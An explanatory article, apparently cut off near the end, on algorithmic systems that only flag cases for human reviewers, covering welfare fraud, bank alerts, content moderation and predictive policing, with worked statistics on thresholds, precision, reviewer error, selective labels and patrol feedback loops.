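# AI systems that only flag cases, and the people who decide on the flags

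## What a flag-only system is

A flag-only system is software that picks out cases but leaves the decision on each one to a person. Welfare agencies use such systems to find claims that may be fraudulent, banks use them to find transfers that may be money laundering, and police forces use them to find faces in a crowd that resemble those of wanted people. Some of these systems use machine learning, which means they learned patterns from past cases, while others follow a handful of rules that an employee wrote. Either kind can be flag-only, because the term describes who makes the decision.

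A flag is an output that marks a case for human attention without deciding it. A system is flag-only if its outputs have no effect on the person concerned until a human acts on them. The reviewer is the human who receives the flagged case and decides what to do. Whether the law would count the result as a human decision is a separate question. One test is to imagine that every reviewer stays home for a week. If the flags pile up and nobody outside the organisation notices, the system is flag-only. If posts are still removed or payments still stop, at least part of the system does more than flag.

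### One case from start to finish

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants have to wait for their first payment, but in the meantime they can ask for an advance on it, which they repay monthly. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, provided 1.4 million of these advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a machine-learning model to check requests for fraud before it pays. DWP's public record of this tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes every stage a request goes through.

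When a woman who has just lost her job asks for an advance on her benefit, the benefit's computer system sends the details of her claim to the model in real time. The model uses the characteristics of her claim and the outcomes of past requests to calculate a score, here the probability that her request is fraudulent. The system flags her case only if the score is above a threshold. Somebody at the organisation has to choose that threshold, and the choice determines how many people come under suspicion.

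DWP withholds the architecture of the advances model, but a simpler tool at the same ministry shows how scores and thresholds work. Claimants write to their case managers through an online journal. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) explains that software searches these messages for words and phrases that may point to a pressing risk, and multiplies them by weights to predict how likely the message is to be urgent. If the result is over the chosen threshold, the software marks the message as urgent. According to the official record, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, staff use the mark to answer such messages sooner. A flag can therefore be meant to get help to someone faster rather than to accuse them.

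If the woman's score is above the threshold, her request joins a queue for a DWP employee. The queue also holds some requests from a randomly chosen control group, and the employee sees neither a risk rating nor any sign that a model sent the case. The employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. This decision is the action, and the first point at which anyone can refuse her anything. A refusal does not by itself end her claim to Universal Credit, and she can ask for another advance. At the last stage, appeal, she can challenge the decision like any other payment decision, and DWP has no separate procedure for cases the model flagged.

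If her score had been lower and none of DWP's other fraud checks had picked her out, the payment would have gone through automatically. DWP states that the model does no automated decision-making and that a human always decides. That is true of refusals, but no human reviews these approvals, which go through because nothing was flagged. The term "flag-only" therefore covers only what happens to the people a system flags.

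### Errors, thresholds and overrides

A false flag is a flagged case that lacks the feature the system is meant to detect, such as an honest claim in the fraud queue. A missed case has the feature but gets through, either because the system never flagged it or because the reviewer cleared it.

The number of errors of each kind depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have the feature. In an invented example where 20 of every 1,000 requests are fraudulent, the base rate is 2%, and the system could wrongly flag any of the other 980. Lowering the threshold flags more of the fraudulent requests but also more of the honest ones, and raising it flags fewer of both. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

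An override is a reviewer's decision that goes against the flag or recommendation. The DWP employee who pays a flagged request has overridden the model without knowing that it flagged the request.

The harm a false flag does depends on how far the case has got. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot starting that February, has separate terms for mistakes found at different stages. Cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, the software gives each pair of images a similarity score, and a score above the threshold generates an alert. If the operator compares the images and sees that the faces differ, the force counts a "false alert", and the passer-by may never know. If an officer approaches the person before finding the mistake, it is a "confirmed false alert". The force also measures its false alert rate twice, once on the raw output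 and once after the operator has discarded the alerts that look wrong.

### Other ways to divide the work

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, collected examples of several arrangements between people and automated systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Some systems decide alone, or nearly so. For example, in 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades using their schools' past results, and the outside advisory group it had set up had no power to change how the algorithm worked on anyone's grade.

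Other systems act unless a person objects. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. An adviser who disagreed had to override the category. A self-driving test car with a safety driver works the same way, but much faster. In both cases, the system's decision takes effect if the person is absent or inattentive.

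Systems that advise on every case are harder to tell apart from flag-only systems, because in both a person decides what happens. In 2017 the police in Durham, in northern England, introduced a tool called HART that rated suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, while officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. HART advised officers on cases they had to decide anyway, whereas a flag determines which cases a person examines in the first place. An officer who receives a rating for every suspect therefore sees what low-risk cases look like, while a reviewer who receives only flagged cases may never see an ordinary one.

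A single model can serve several of these arrangements at once. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, one model might predict whether a post is hate speech. A separate system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta says most removals are automatic. Reviewers get the posts that the software cannot classify with confidence. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a post that may be bullying, depending on how the people involved know each other. The software sends it to reviewers with the right language and expertise. Only the posts sent to reviewers are in a flag-only arrangement, and a change in the enforcement settings could take them out of it without any change to the model.

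### Where the definition strains

Some screens show a default recommendation alongside the score or in place of it, so the reviewer finds one answer already selected. *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), by Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania where this happens with certain high-scoring and low-scoring calls. The system is still flag-only if nothing happens until a person confirms the selection, but if the selection takes effect automatically after a deadline, the system acts unless a person objects. The two designs can look identical on the screen. Even when a person must confirm, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing because the reviewer has to change the selection.

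It seems fair to call a ranked list a flag-only system if its reviewers never reach the end of it. Meta, for example, orders the posts that await human review by how much harm they could do, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. Suppose that the reviewers on some list get through 5,000 entries a day and never open the rest. The list then has a threshold at entry 5,000, although nobody chose it. Only the posts above that line get a person's attention, and flagging does no more than that. The threshold depends on staffing, and it moves whenever staff fall ill or traffic rises.

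The awkward example is the one that this section has already followed from start to finish.

According to BBC News' *Universal Credit*, when the advances model scores a request as risky, DWP holds the payment until an employee has dealt with the referral. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, gives a median delay of one day for flagged requests that an employee later approved. DWP considers this minimal, and for many claimants it may be, but people ask for an advance because they need money before their first payment, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. If no one reviewed referrals for a week, flagged claimants would go a week without the money. On a strict reading, the model is flag-only for refusals but automatic for delays, which an employee can't undo by releasing a wrongly flagged payment.

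### Deployments compared

Bank alerts come closest to a pure flag-only system. The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) and related rules require American banks to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US bank regulators, tells examiners how to check that they do. Under the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the 30-day period for filing a report starts once somebody has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious. A software alert alone does not start it, because an inheritance or a house sale can also trigger an alert.

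The bank also does not have to establish that a crime took place. That is law enforcement's job, so the bank's report is in effect a flag for the next set of reviewers. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed a report, so the customer has no ordinary way to contest it.

In predictive policing, the flagged case may be a place. PredPol, which became the most widely used such software in the United States, marked boxes roughly 500 feet across on a map, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. Such a mark leaves the response unusually open. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Renée Cummings noted that the risk depends on the response, which might be better lighting and a cleaned-up park, or harassment and unconstitutional searches.

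| Deployment | What the system flags | Who decides | If nobody acts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare fraud (Universal Credit advances) | A request with a high predicted risk of fraud | A DWP employee | The payment stays on hold | DWP; BBC News |
| Bank transaction alerts | Unusual account activity | A final decision maker at the bank, after an investigation | No report goes to the authorities | FFIEC |
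| Content moderation (Facebook, Instagram) | A post that may break the rules | A member of a review team | The post stays up, unless software acts on it | Meta |
| Child protection hotline | A report of suspected abuse or neglect, with a risk score | A call screener and a supervisor | The report waits for a decision | Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
| Predictive policing (PredPol) | A small area on a map | Police commanders and patrol officers | Patrols stay as they were | R Street Institute |
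| Face matching at railway stations | A passer-by who resembles someone on a watchlist | A police officer at the scene | The person walks on | British Transport Police |

In most of these deployments, nothing happens to the flagged person if no one acts on the flag. But welfare claimants get no money when no one acts, and at a child protection hotline, a child in the flagged family may suffer.

### What organisations expect of the reviewer

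Organisations keep a person in the process partly in the hope that the person will catch the system's errors. DWP calls the human decision its "ultimate safeguard". British Transport Police tells officers to consider whether the flagged person's appearance, the surroundings or the system itself may have affected an alert, and does not accept an alert alone as grounds for arrest, search or detention.

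Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of oversight "error detection". In their account, it works only to the extent that the errors are detectable, the overseer can spot them and the available interventions help. A flag-only system also limits this oversight, because the reviewer can correct a false flag but normally doesn't see the cases the software didn't flag.

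The other hope is that the person will carry responsibility, so that a claimant or a court can ask a named official for reasons. An organisation can fulfil this hope without fulfilling the first, because an official who confirms every flag without reading it still signs the decisions. The EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for what the system does. Gaube and colleagues describe an "illusion of human control" in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

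## What a flag is worth as evidence

How much a reviewer can do about a system's errors depends partly on how many are in the queue. When a system looks for something rare, false flags often outnumber true ones, even if it is good at telling the two kinds of case apart. An invented welfare agency can illustrate why.

### From base rate to precision

The agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims (its detection rate) and 5% of the honest ones (its false-flag rate). It therefore flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and misses 200. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the feature sought. Here it is 800 out of 5,750, or about 14%, so about six in seven flagged claims are honest.

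If b is the base rate, h the detection rate and f the false-flag rate, then:

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the share of all claims that are both fraudulent and flagged. The bottom line adds the share that are honest but flagged. The 80% is the chance that the model flags a fraudster, though it is easy to misread as the chance that a flagged claimant is a fraudster.

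The flag is still evidence of fraud. Before the flag, the odds of fraud were 1 to 99. The flag multiplies them by h/f, which is 16, and the resulting odds of 16 to 99 are the same 14%. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the flag and does not depend on how common fraud is. But precision depends on the base rate, so the same model would have a precision of 64% at a base rate of 10% and less than 2% at a base rate of 0.1%.

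Overall accuracy does not show the problem. The model is right about nearly 95% of claims, but software that never flagged anybody would be right about 99%.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer, Anna, confirms 90% of the true flags and clears 90% of the false ones. She confirms 720 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so about 59% of the claims she confirms are fraudulent. Although she judges 90% of the flags correctly, about two in five of the people she penalises are honest, because false flags in her queue outnumber true ones by about six to one. She also clears 80 fraudulent claims, which raises the number of missed cases from 200 to 280.

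Her colleague Ben also confirms 90% of the true flags, but he confirms 60% of the false ones too. If he reviewed the same queue, he would penalise 2,970 honest people, and only about 20% of the claims he confirmed would be fraudulent. Anna's confirmation multiplies the odds of fraud by 9 (90% divided by 10%), and Ben's multiplies them by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%). A reviewer who confirmed everything would multiply them by 1 and leave precision at 14%.

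Anna and Ben catch the same number of fraudsters, so an agency that counted only the fraud it caught would see no difference between them.

### When the same features mislead both

Ben need not be careless, or even worse than Anna on an ordinary test. Suppose the agency gives each of them a random sample of honest claims, and each wrongly suspects 10% of them. Call this error rate r. If a reviewer's errors are independent of the model's, the chance that both are wrong about an honest claim is the product of their error rates:

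P(both wrong) = f × r = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Out of 99,000 honest claims, that is Anna's 495. If the reviewer's errors are not independent of the model's, the agency needs the reviewer's error rate on the honest claims the model flags. Ben's is 60%, so the joint error rate is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 2,970 claims. He can still score 90% on the random sample because the model flags only one honest claim in twenty. He wrongly suspects 60% of the flagged honest claims but only about 7% of the rest.

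The general formula adds a term for the correlation ρ between the two errors:

P(both wrong) = f × r + ρ × √(f(1 − f) × r(1 − r))

Anna's ρ is 0 and Ben's is about 0.38. Ben's moderate correlation multiplies the number of honest people penalised by six. In the worst case, the reviewer would misjudge every honest claim that the model wrongly flagged. All 4,950 false flags would then stand, and the reviewer could still pass the test with a score of 90%.

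The model and the reviewer make the same errors when they rely on the same features. For example, an honest market trader may receive her income in irregular cash deposits. The model flags her because irregular deposits were common in past fraud cases, and the reviewer sees the deposits in her file and finds them suspicious too. Their agreement rests on one piece of evidence. DWP hides the model's score from its employees, which stops the score from swaying them, but they may still read a file containing the features that raised it. Phoning the trader or checking her invoices would add information the model did not have.

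Published models of joint decisions sometimes assume that the people and the AI make errors independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, considers a second person who settles disagreements between a person and an AI. To find how often the second person upholds the first person's correct answer when the AI's answer is wrong, it multiplies the probabilities that the first person is right, that the AI is wrong and that the second person is right. If some cases are hard for everybody, the product is wrong.

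### Moving the threshold

The agency could shrink the queue by raising the threshold. The table below shows the effect, assuming that the scores of honest and fraudulent claims form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the example's 80% and 5%.

| False-flag rate | Detection rate | Claims to review | False flags | Missed by the model | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
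| 20% | 95% | 20,750 | 19,800 | 50 | 5% |
| 5% | 80% | 5,750 | 4,950 | 200 | 14% |
| 1% | 56% | 1,554 | 990 | 436 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 372 | 99 | 727 | 73% |

Raising the threshold until only 1% of honest claims are flagged cuts the workload by almost three quarters, but the model then misses more than twice as much fraud. Lowering it until 20% of honest claims are flagged adds 15,000 claims to the queue, but only 150 of them, or 1%, are fraudulent, which is no better than picking claims at random. Precision across the whole queue would still be 5%, so an agency that looked only at that figure might not notice that the added flags were uninformative.

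The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of a model's quality, is the chance that a random fraudulent case scores higher than a random honest one. For the invented model it is about 0.96 whatever the threshold or base rate, so it is of little use for judging the queue. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) calls the measure unreliable for operations when only about one transaction in 1,000 is laundering. Because each alert takes an analyst about an hour, the paper instead sets a threshold at which at least 90% of alerts in a trial period are correct, then measures how much laundering the model still finds.

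Real banks face the same trade-off. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) describes a second model that scored the alerts one bank's rules had already produced. It removed 80% of the false alerts and kept over 90% of the true ones. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts had been suspicious, so only about one in eight of the remaining alerts would be true. Several of the researchers worked for Feedzai and used its in-house software. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the field, reports that a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases.

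In *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes how banks choose their thresholds. Some start from a statistical rule, such as a set number of standard deviations above a customer group's average transaction. The report also describes testing above and below the line, in which a bank adjusts the current threshold to look for a better setting. This test can show what the extra flags from a lower threshold are worth, which the average precision cannot.

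### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can produce many wrongful penalties either by being bad at telling honest claims from fraudulent ones or by being too ready to confirm flags. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In the theory, each file gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious the claim is. The impressions from honest and fraudulent files form two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer confirms the flag on every claim that seems more suspicious than some cut-off.

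Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of claim apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. It is 0 halfway between the curves, positive for someone reluctant to say yes and negative for someone quick to. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the formulas:

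d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true flags the reviewer confirms, F is the share of false flags the reviewer confirms, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Since z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28, Anna has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. Ben confirms 60% of false flags, and z(0.6) is 0.25, so his d′ is 1.03 and his c is −0.77. His lower d′ means he is less able to tell the claims apart, and his negative c means he is more inclined to confirm a flag.

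Now suppose a manager tells both of them to be stricter. Their criteria move, but their sensitivity stays the same.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Fraudulent claims confirmed (of 800) | Honest claims confirmed (of 4,950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2.56 | 0 | 720 | 495 |
| Anna, stricter | 2.56 | 0.77 | 556 | 99 |
| Ben | 1.03 | −0.77 | 720 | 2,970 |
| Ben, stricter | 1.03 | 0 | 557 | 1,503 |

The instruction halves Ben's wrongful penalties, but he now lets 243 fraudulent claims through. He and the stricter Anna catch almost exactly the same amount of fraud, but he still penalises 15 times as many honest people as she does. He would need better information or training to close that gap.

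The best criterion depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. The agency's queue has about 6.2 honest claims for each fraudulent one. If both errors are equally bad, a reviewer should confirm a claim as fraudulent only when its file is at least 6.2 times as likely to come from a fraudulent claimant as from an honest one. If penalising an honest person is five times as bad as missing a fraudster, the figure rises to 31. Even if both errors are equally bad, Anna's seemingly neutral criterion of 0 leads her to confirm fraud too readily, because it doesn't account for the high proportion of honest people in her queue. Her stricter setting is close to the best one, leaving aside any effect that the rarity of fraud has on her attention.

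Without the model, the required ratio would be 99. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives the general rule that a person should be readier to say yes after an alert and less ready without one. The rule holds as long as the file adds independent evidence. A reviewer who requires less evidence because of the flag, and then treats the trader's irregular deposits as a further reason for suspicion, counts the deposits twice, because the flag already reflects them.

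Studies of people working with AI usually report either accuracy or how often people agree with the system. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) objects that neither measure shows whether the system's design has shifted people's criterion. To measure such a shift, researchers need enough cases whose true answer they know.

### How precise money-laundering alerts are

In the invented queue, 14% of flags are true, which is higher than most published figures for bank alerts. One of the lowest figures comes from *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 2018 one community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 of them and filed nine suspicious activity reports, equal to about 0.1% of the alerts. These are actual counts, but they come from one bank in a group of 11 that GAO did not choose to represent the industry.

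*Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry body, gives a much larger count. Nineteen US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports. Dividing reports by alerts gives 4%, which is probably too high because the alerts concern only money laundering, while the reports also cover fraud, as FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives them, notes in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). FinCEN also quotes 42% from the same study, but that is the share of cases that led to a report, and an alert becomes a case only after somebody has decided that it isn't a false positive.

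Many other figures are second-hand. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) puts false alerts at over 90%, and *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) puts them above 95%. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says they can exceed 98%. All three take their figures from earlier publications, so their rough agreement adds little evidence. Swift, the banks' messaging network, gives a range of 70% to 95% and admits that the data are difficult to collate.

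Flagging systems can have high precision. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that at one institution looking for money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move money), 61% of alerts from the old rules were productive, compared with over 89% from a new machine-learning system. The trial lasted one month and involved three analysts.

Results from test data require more caution. The model in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms* reached a precision of 50% on synthetic data in which 20% of accounts were suspicious. It flagged 60% of the suspicious accounts and 15% of the innocent ones. If only 1% of accounts were suspicious, the same rates would give a precision of about 4%, slightly worse than the one-in-twenty yield that the model is meant to improve on. The paper says that precision would fall with real data.

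A deeper weakness of nearly all these figures is that an alert counts as "true" if a reviewer upheld it, whether or not anyone laundered money. If the invented agency measured its model this way, it would report a precision of 21% with Anna as the reviewer and 64% with Ben, who is the worse reviewer, although the real figure is 14% in both cases. Banks in the HKMA's review measure performance partly by the share of alerts that end in a report, and that share rises if staff just become more willing to file.

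Law enforcement's use of the reports doesn't show how many of the original alerts concerned real laundering either. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. That figure may understate how useful the reports were, because investigators can search the filings without contacting the bank. The US tax authority's criminal investigators checked 94% of their cases against the filings in a single year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026), though a search may not find a match.

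## Cases that are never flagged, and predictive policing

At the invented agency, Anna and Ben open only the claims that the model flags, so they never see the 200 frauds it misses, and the agency may not notice those either. Even if every investigation reached the right answer, the agency would know of only the 800 frauds that the model flagged. From its records, it would calculate a detection rate of 100%, when the true rate is 80%.

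### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as "fraudulent" or "honest". Selective labels arise when an earlier decision determines which cases get labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied the related problem of verification bias. For example, if doctors order the definitive test only for patients they already suspect are ill, the results don't show how many sick patients a cheaper test misses. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of selective labels from child welfare, policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

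The agency's own data barely limit what its detection rate could be. If none of the unflagged claims were fraudulent, the rate would be 100%. If all of them were, it would be less than 1%, which is unrealistic but consistent with the records.

The outcome of an investigated case can be a misleading guide to a similar case that nobody investigated. A child protection screener may hear fear in a caller's voice and send out an investigator, then close another case with an identical-looking file without investigating. The outcome of the first case would exaggerate the risk in the second. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the decision-maker saw something the algorithm cannot, the data may only narrow the range of estimates for how well the algorithm would perform.

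Retraining can make the problem worse. The agency wants its model to learn P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a claim with features X is fraudulent. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, a model trained only on investigated cases learns P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) instead, where D = 1 means a person chose to investigate. If the old model never flags claims with forged tenancy agreements, the new model gets no examples of this fraud. If the agency also records every uninvestigated claim as honest, the new model learns to treat these forgeries as a sign of honesty.

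The same paper proposes learning from the experts' decisions where they consistently dismiss a type of case. That is reasonable if the experts are right, but the model will copy any blind spot they share. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses clinicians' guesses about how patients would have recovered under a different treatment decision. Both methods use expert judgement in place of the missing outcomes.

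### Reviewing a random sample

A more direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If the agency sampled 5,000 of its 94,250 unflagged claims, it would expect to find about 11 frauds. Each sampled claim represents about 19 unflagged ones, so the agency would estimate that it had missed about 200 frauds. Chance could easily move that estimate anywhere from 80 to 320, which would put the detection rate between 71% and 91%, but even this rough estimate is far more useful than none.

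A smaller sample can be misleadingly reassuring. A check of 1,000 claims has a 12% chance of finding no fraud, and even then there could still be about 280 missed frauds.

A random sample of 5,000 nearly doubles the reviewers' workload and subjects almost 5,000 honest people to an investigation without grounds for suspicion. Banks' testing below the line takes less work, but it examines cases just under the threshold, and a forged tenancy agreement might score close to zero. A random sample can catch such a case whatever its score. The sampled cases can also go into the training data if each counts about 19 times. Reviewers should not know which cases come from the sample, and DWP ensures this by leaving its control group unmarked in the queue.

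### How patrols produce their own evidence

In predictive policing, selective labels can create a feedback loop. Officers discover some crimes, such as drug dealing, only where they patrol. If those discoveries enter the records used to decide where to patrol next, flagging an area adds to the evidence for flagging it again.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but because of past policing, 60 crimes are on record in the first and 40 in the second. One patrol visits the district with more recorded crimes each day and records 5 more there. After ten visits, the totals are 110 and 40. The first district now seems to have almost three times as much crime as the second, which the patrol has never visited. The table compares this rule with some alternatives, using average results where the patrol's route depends on chance.

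| Where the patrol goes | What enters the records | Records after ten days | First district's share | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the higher record | Patrol discoveries | 110 and 40 | 73% | 100% |
| To each district in proportion to its record | Patrol discoveries | 90 and 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Always to the higher record | Discoveries, plus 5 victim reports a day from each district | 160 and 90 | 64% | 67% |
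| To each district equally often | Patrol discoveries | 85 and 65 | 57% | 50% |

Only the patrol that ignores the records eventually learns that the districts are equal.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves similar results with a model of coloured balls in an urn. Each ball is a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day an officer draws a ball, visits that district and puts the ball back. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. When crime rates are equal, the long-run share of each colour is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Starting from 60 and 40 balls, the first district's share ends up between 50% and 70% about 95% of the time. It averages 60% however long the patrols continue, so they don't tend to correct the imbalance in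 the starting records.

Even a small difference in crime rates eventually causes the feedback loop to send all patrols to one district. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% of the time in the other, the second ends up with every patrol, although it would get only 52% if patrols were divided in proportion to those rates.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already found such a loop in a 2016 simulation. As Ensign and colleagues describe it, Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California, and used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. The algorithm kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, which were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). Ensign and colleagues reused the data for two Oakland areas with 609 and 7 recorded incidents.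 Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 61% of the patrols, but in the urn model it ended up with all of them.

### Do victim reports break the loop?

An obvious objection is that much crime data comes from victims, who call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the urn model, this makes a large difference. If reports and discoveries count equally, the long-run share x of the first district satisfies

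x = (x × d₁ + r₁) / (x × d₁ + r₁ + (1 − x) × d₂ + r₂)

where d is the rate at which a visiting patrol discovers crime and r is the rate at which residents report it. Discoveries depend on how often the patrol visits, but reports do not. Setting both rates to 11% in the first district and 10% in the second gives a share of 54%, close to the correct 52% and a long way from 100%.

The objection also limits what the Oakland simulation can show about PredPol in practice. Police often find drug offences by looking for them, but the software's trial in Los Angeles covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which usually have a victim who may report the crime.

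Still, the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, but real reporting is patchy. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's actual algorithm, it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many victim reports in the data. Victim reports weaken the loop, but how much depends on the type of crime and on who calls the police.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair. If the patrol goes to one district 90% of the time, the police should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. This corrects for patrolling one district more often, much as counting each sampled claim 19 times does for the agency. In their simulations, the predictions then settled around the correct shares. But the repair only works if the patrol visits every district at least occasionally. If it always goes to the district with more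 recorded crime, it discovers no crimes in the other one to give more weight to.

### Did the predictions come true?

If officers visit a flagged place and no crime occurs, the prediction may have been wrong, or the visit may have prevented the crime. Flagged claims don't raise this difficulty. The fairest test of predictions about places therefore uses ones that nobody acted on.

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports such "silent tests" of the algorithm behind PredPol. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes that can have aftershocks. Each square of the map, 150 metres on a side, has a constant background risk, and every crime there adds risk that fades over time. In one Los Angeles division, on days when officers did not receive the algorithm's predictions, 4.7% of crimes fell within the 20 squares it chose for each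 shift. A police analyst's squares contained 2.1%, and random squares would have contained about 1%. In two divisions in Kent, England, the algorithm's squares contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, and the analyst's contained 6.8% and 4.0%.

Plainfield, New Jersey, ran another silent test, apparently by accident. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examined 23,760 predictions that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for the city's police in 2018. Officers visited only 129 of the predicted locations during the relevant shift. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), city officials said that they never used the software to direct patrols and that these visits were coincidences. In a testimonial on the company's website, a former Plainfield sergeant described training more than 100 officers to patrol the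 predicted locations, but the visit records fit the officials' account better.

Of the 23,631 predictions without a visit, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, a precision below 0.5%. Precision was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault (32 of 5,722) and 0.1% for burglary. It was bound to be low because the software marked 80 boxes a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day. Even if every crime had fallen in exactly one box, precision would have been only about 1.4%. The share of crimes predicted is more informative, and it was also low, at 34 of 336, or 10%. Crimes that nobody reported could not count as matches.

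### Did acting on them reduce crime?

The Los Angeles trial covered 510 days across three police divisions. Each day, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random, and the maps looked the same. Officers were told to "get in the box" when they had time and to choose their own tactics. The average stop lasted 20 minutes.

The trial is known for a 7.4% reduction in crime. Mohler and colleagues derived that figure by relating the number of crimes each day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing algorithm days with analyst days. On algorithm days, 1,000 extra minutes were associated with about one fewer crime. On analyst days, they were associated with about half a crime fewer, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so the trial does not establish that patrols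 following the algorithm worked better.

The time officers spent in the boxes also wasn't assigned at random. They went when they were free, and quiet days leave them more free time, so part of the apparent effect could be low crime leading to more patrolling. In a simpler comparison, using the published counts, the Foothill division had 5.6 crimes a day with either map, and North Hollywood had 8.7 with the algorithm's and 8.9 with the analyst's. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol.

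A 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared predictions with ordinary maps of recent crime. According to RAND, the research institute that evaluated the trial, police in three districts used overtime for special operations on blocks where a model predicted property crime. Three control districts ran overtime operations where crimes had recently occurred. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* reports no significant difference in property crime. It suggests as possible reasons that the police did not carry out the programme as planned, that the trial was too small or that the theory behind it was faulty. RAND found that commanders had trouble recruiting officers and agreeing on how to act on the maps. The model's inputs included juvenile arrest records, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, so past police decisions influenced where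 it sent officers next.

Philadelphia's trial is the most useful for judging flags, because it varied what officers did with them. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. The software, HunchLab, chose three small squares per district for each eight-hour shift. In one group, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll-call and went there if they could. Two other groups added a dedicated car, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The control districts had no access to the software.

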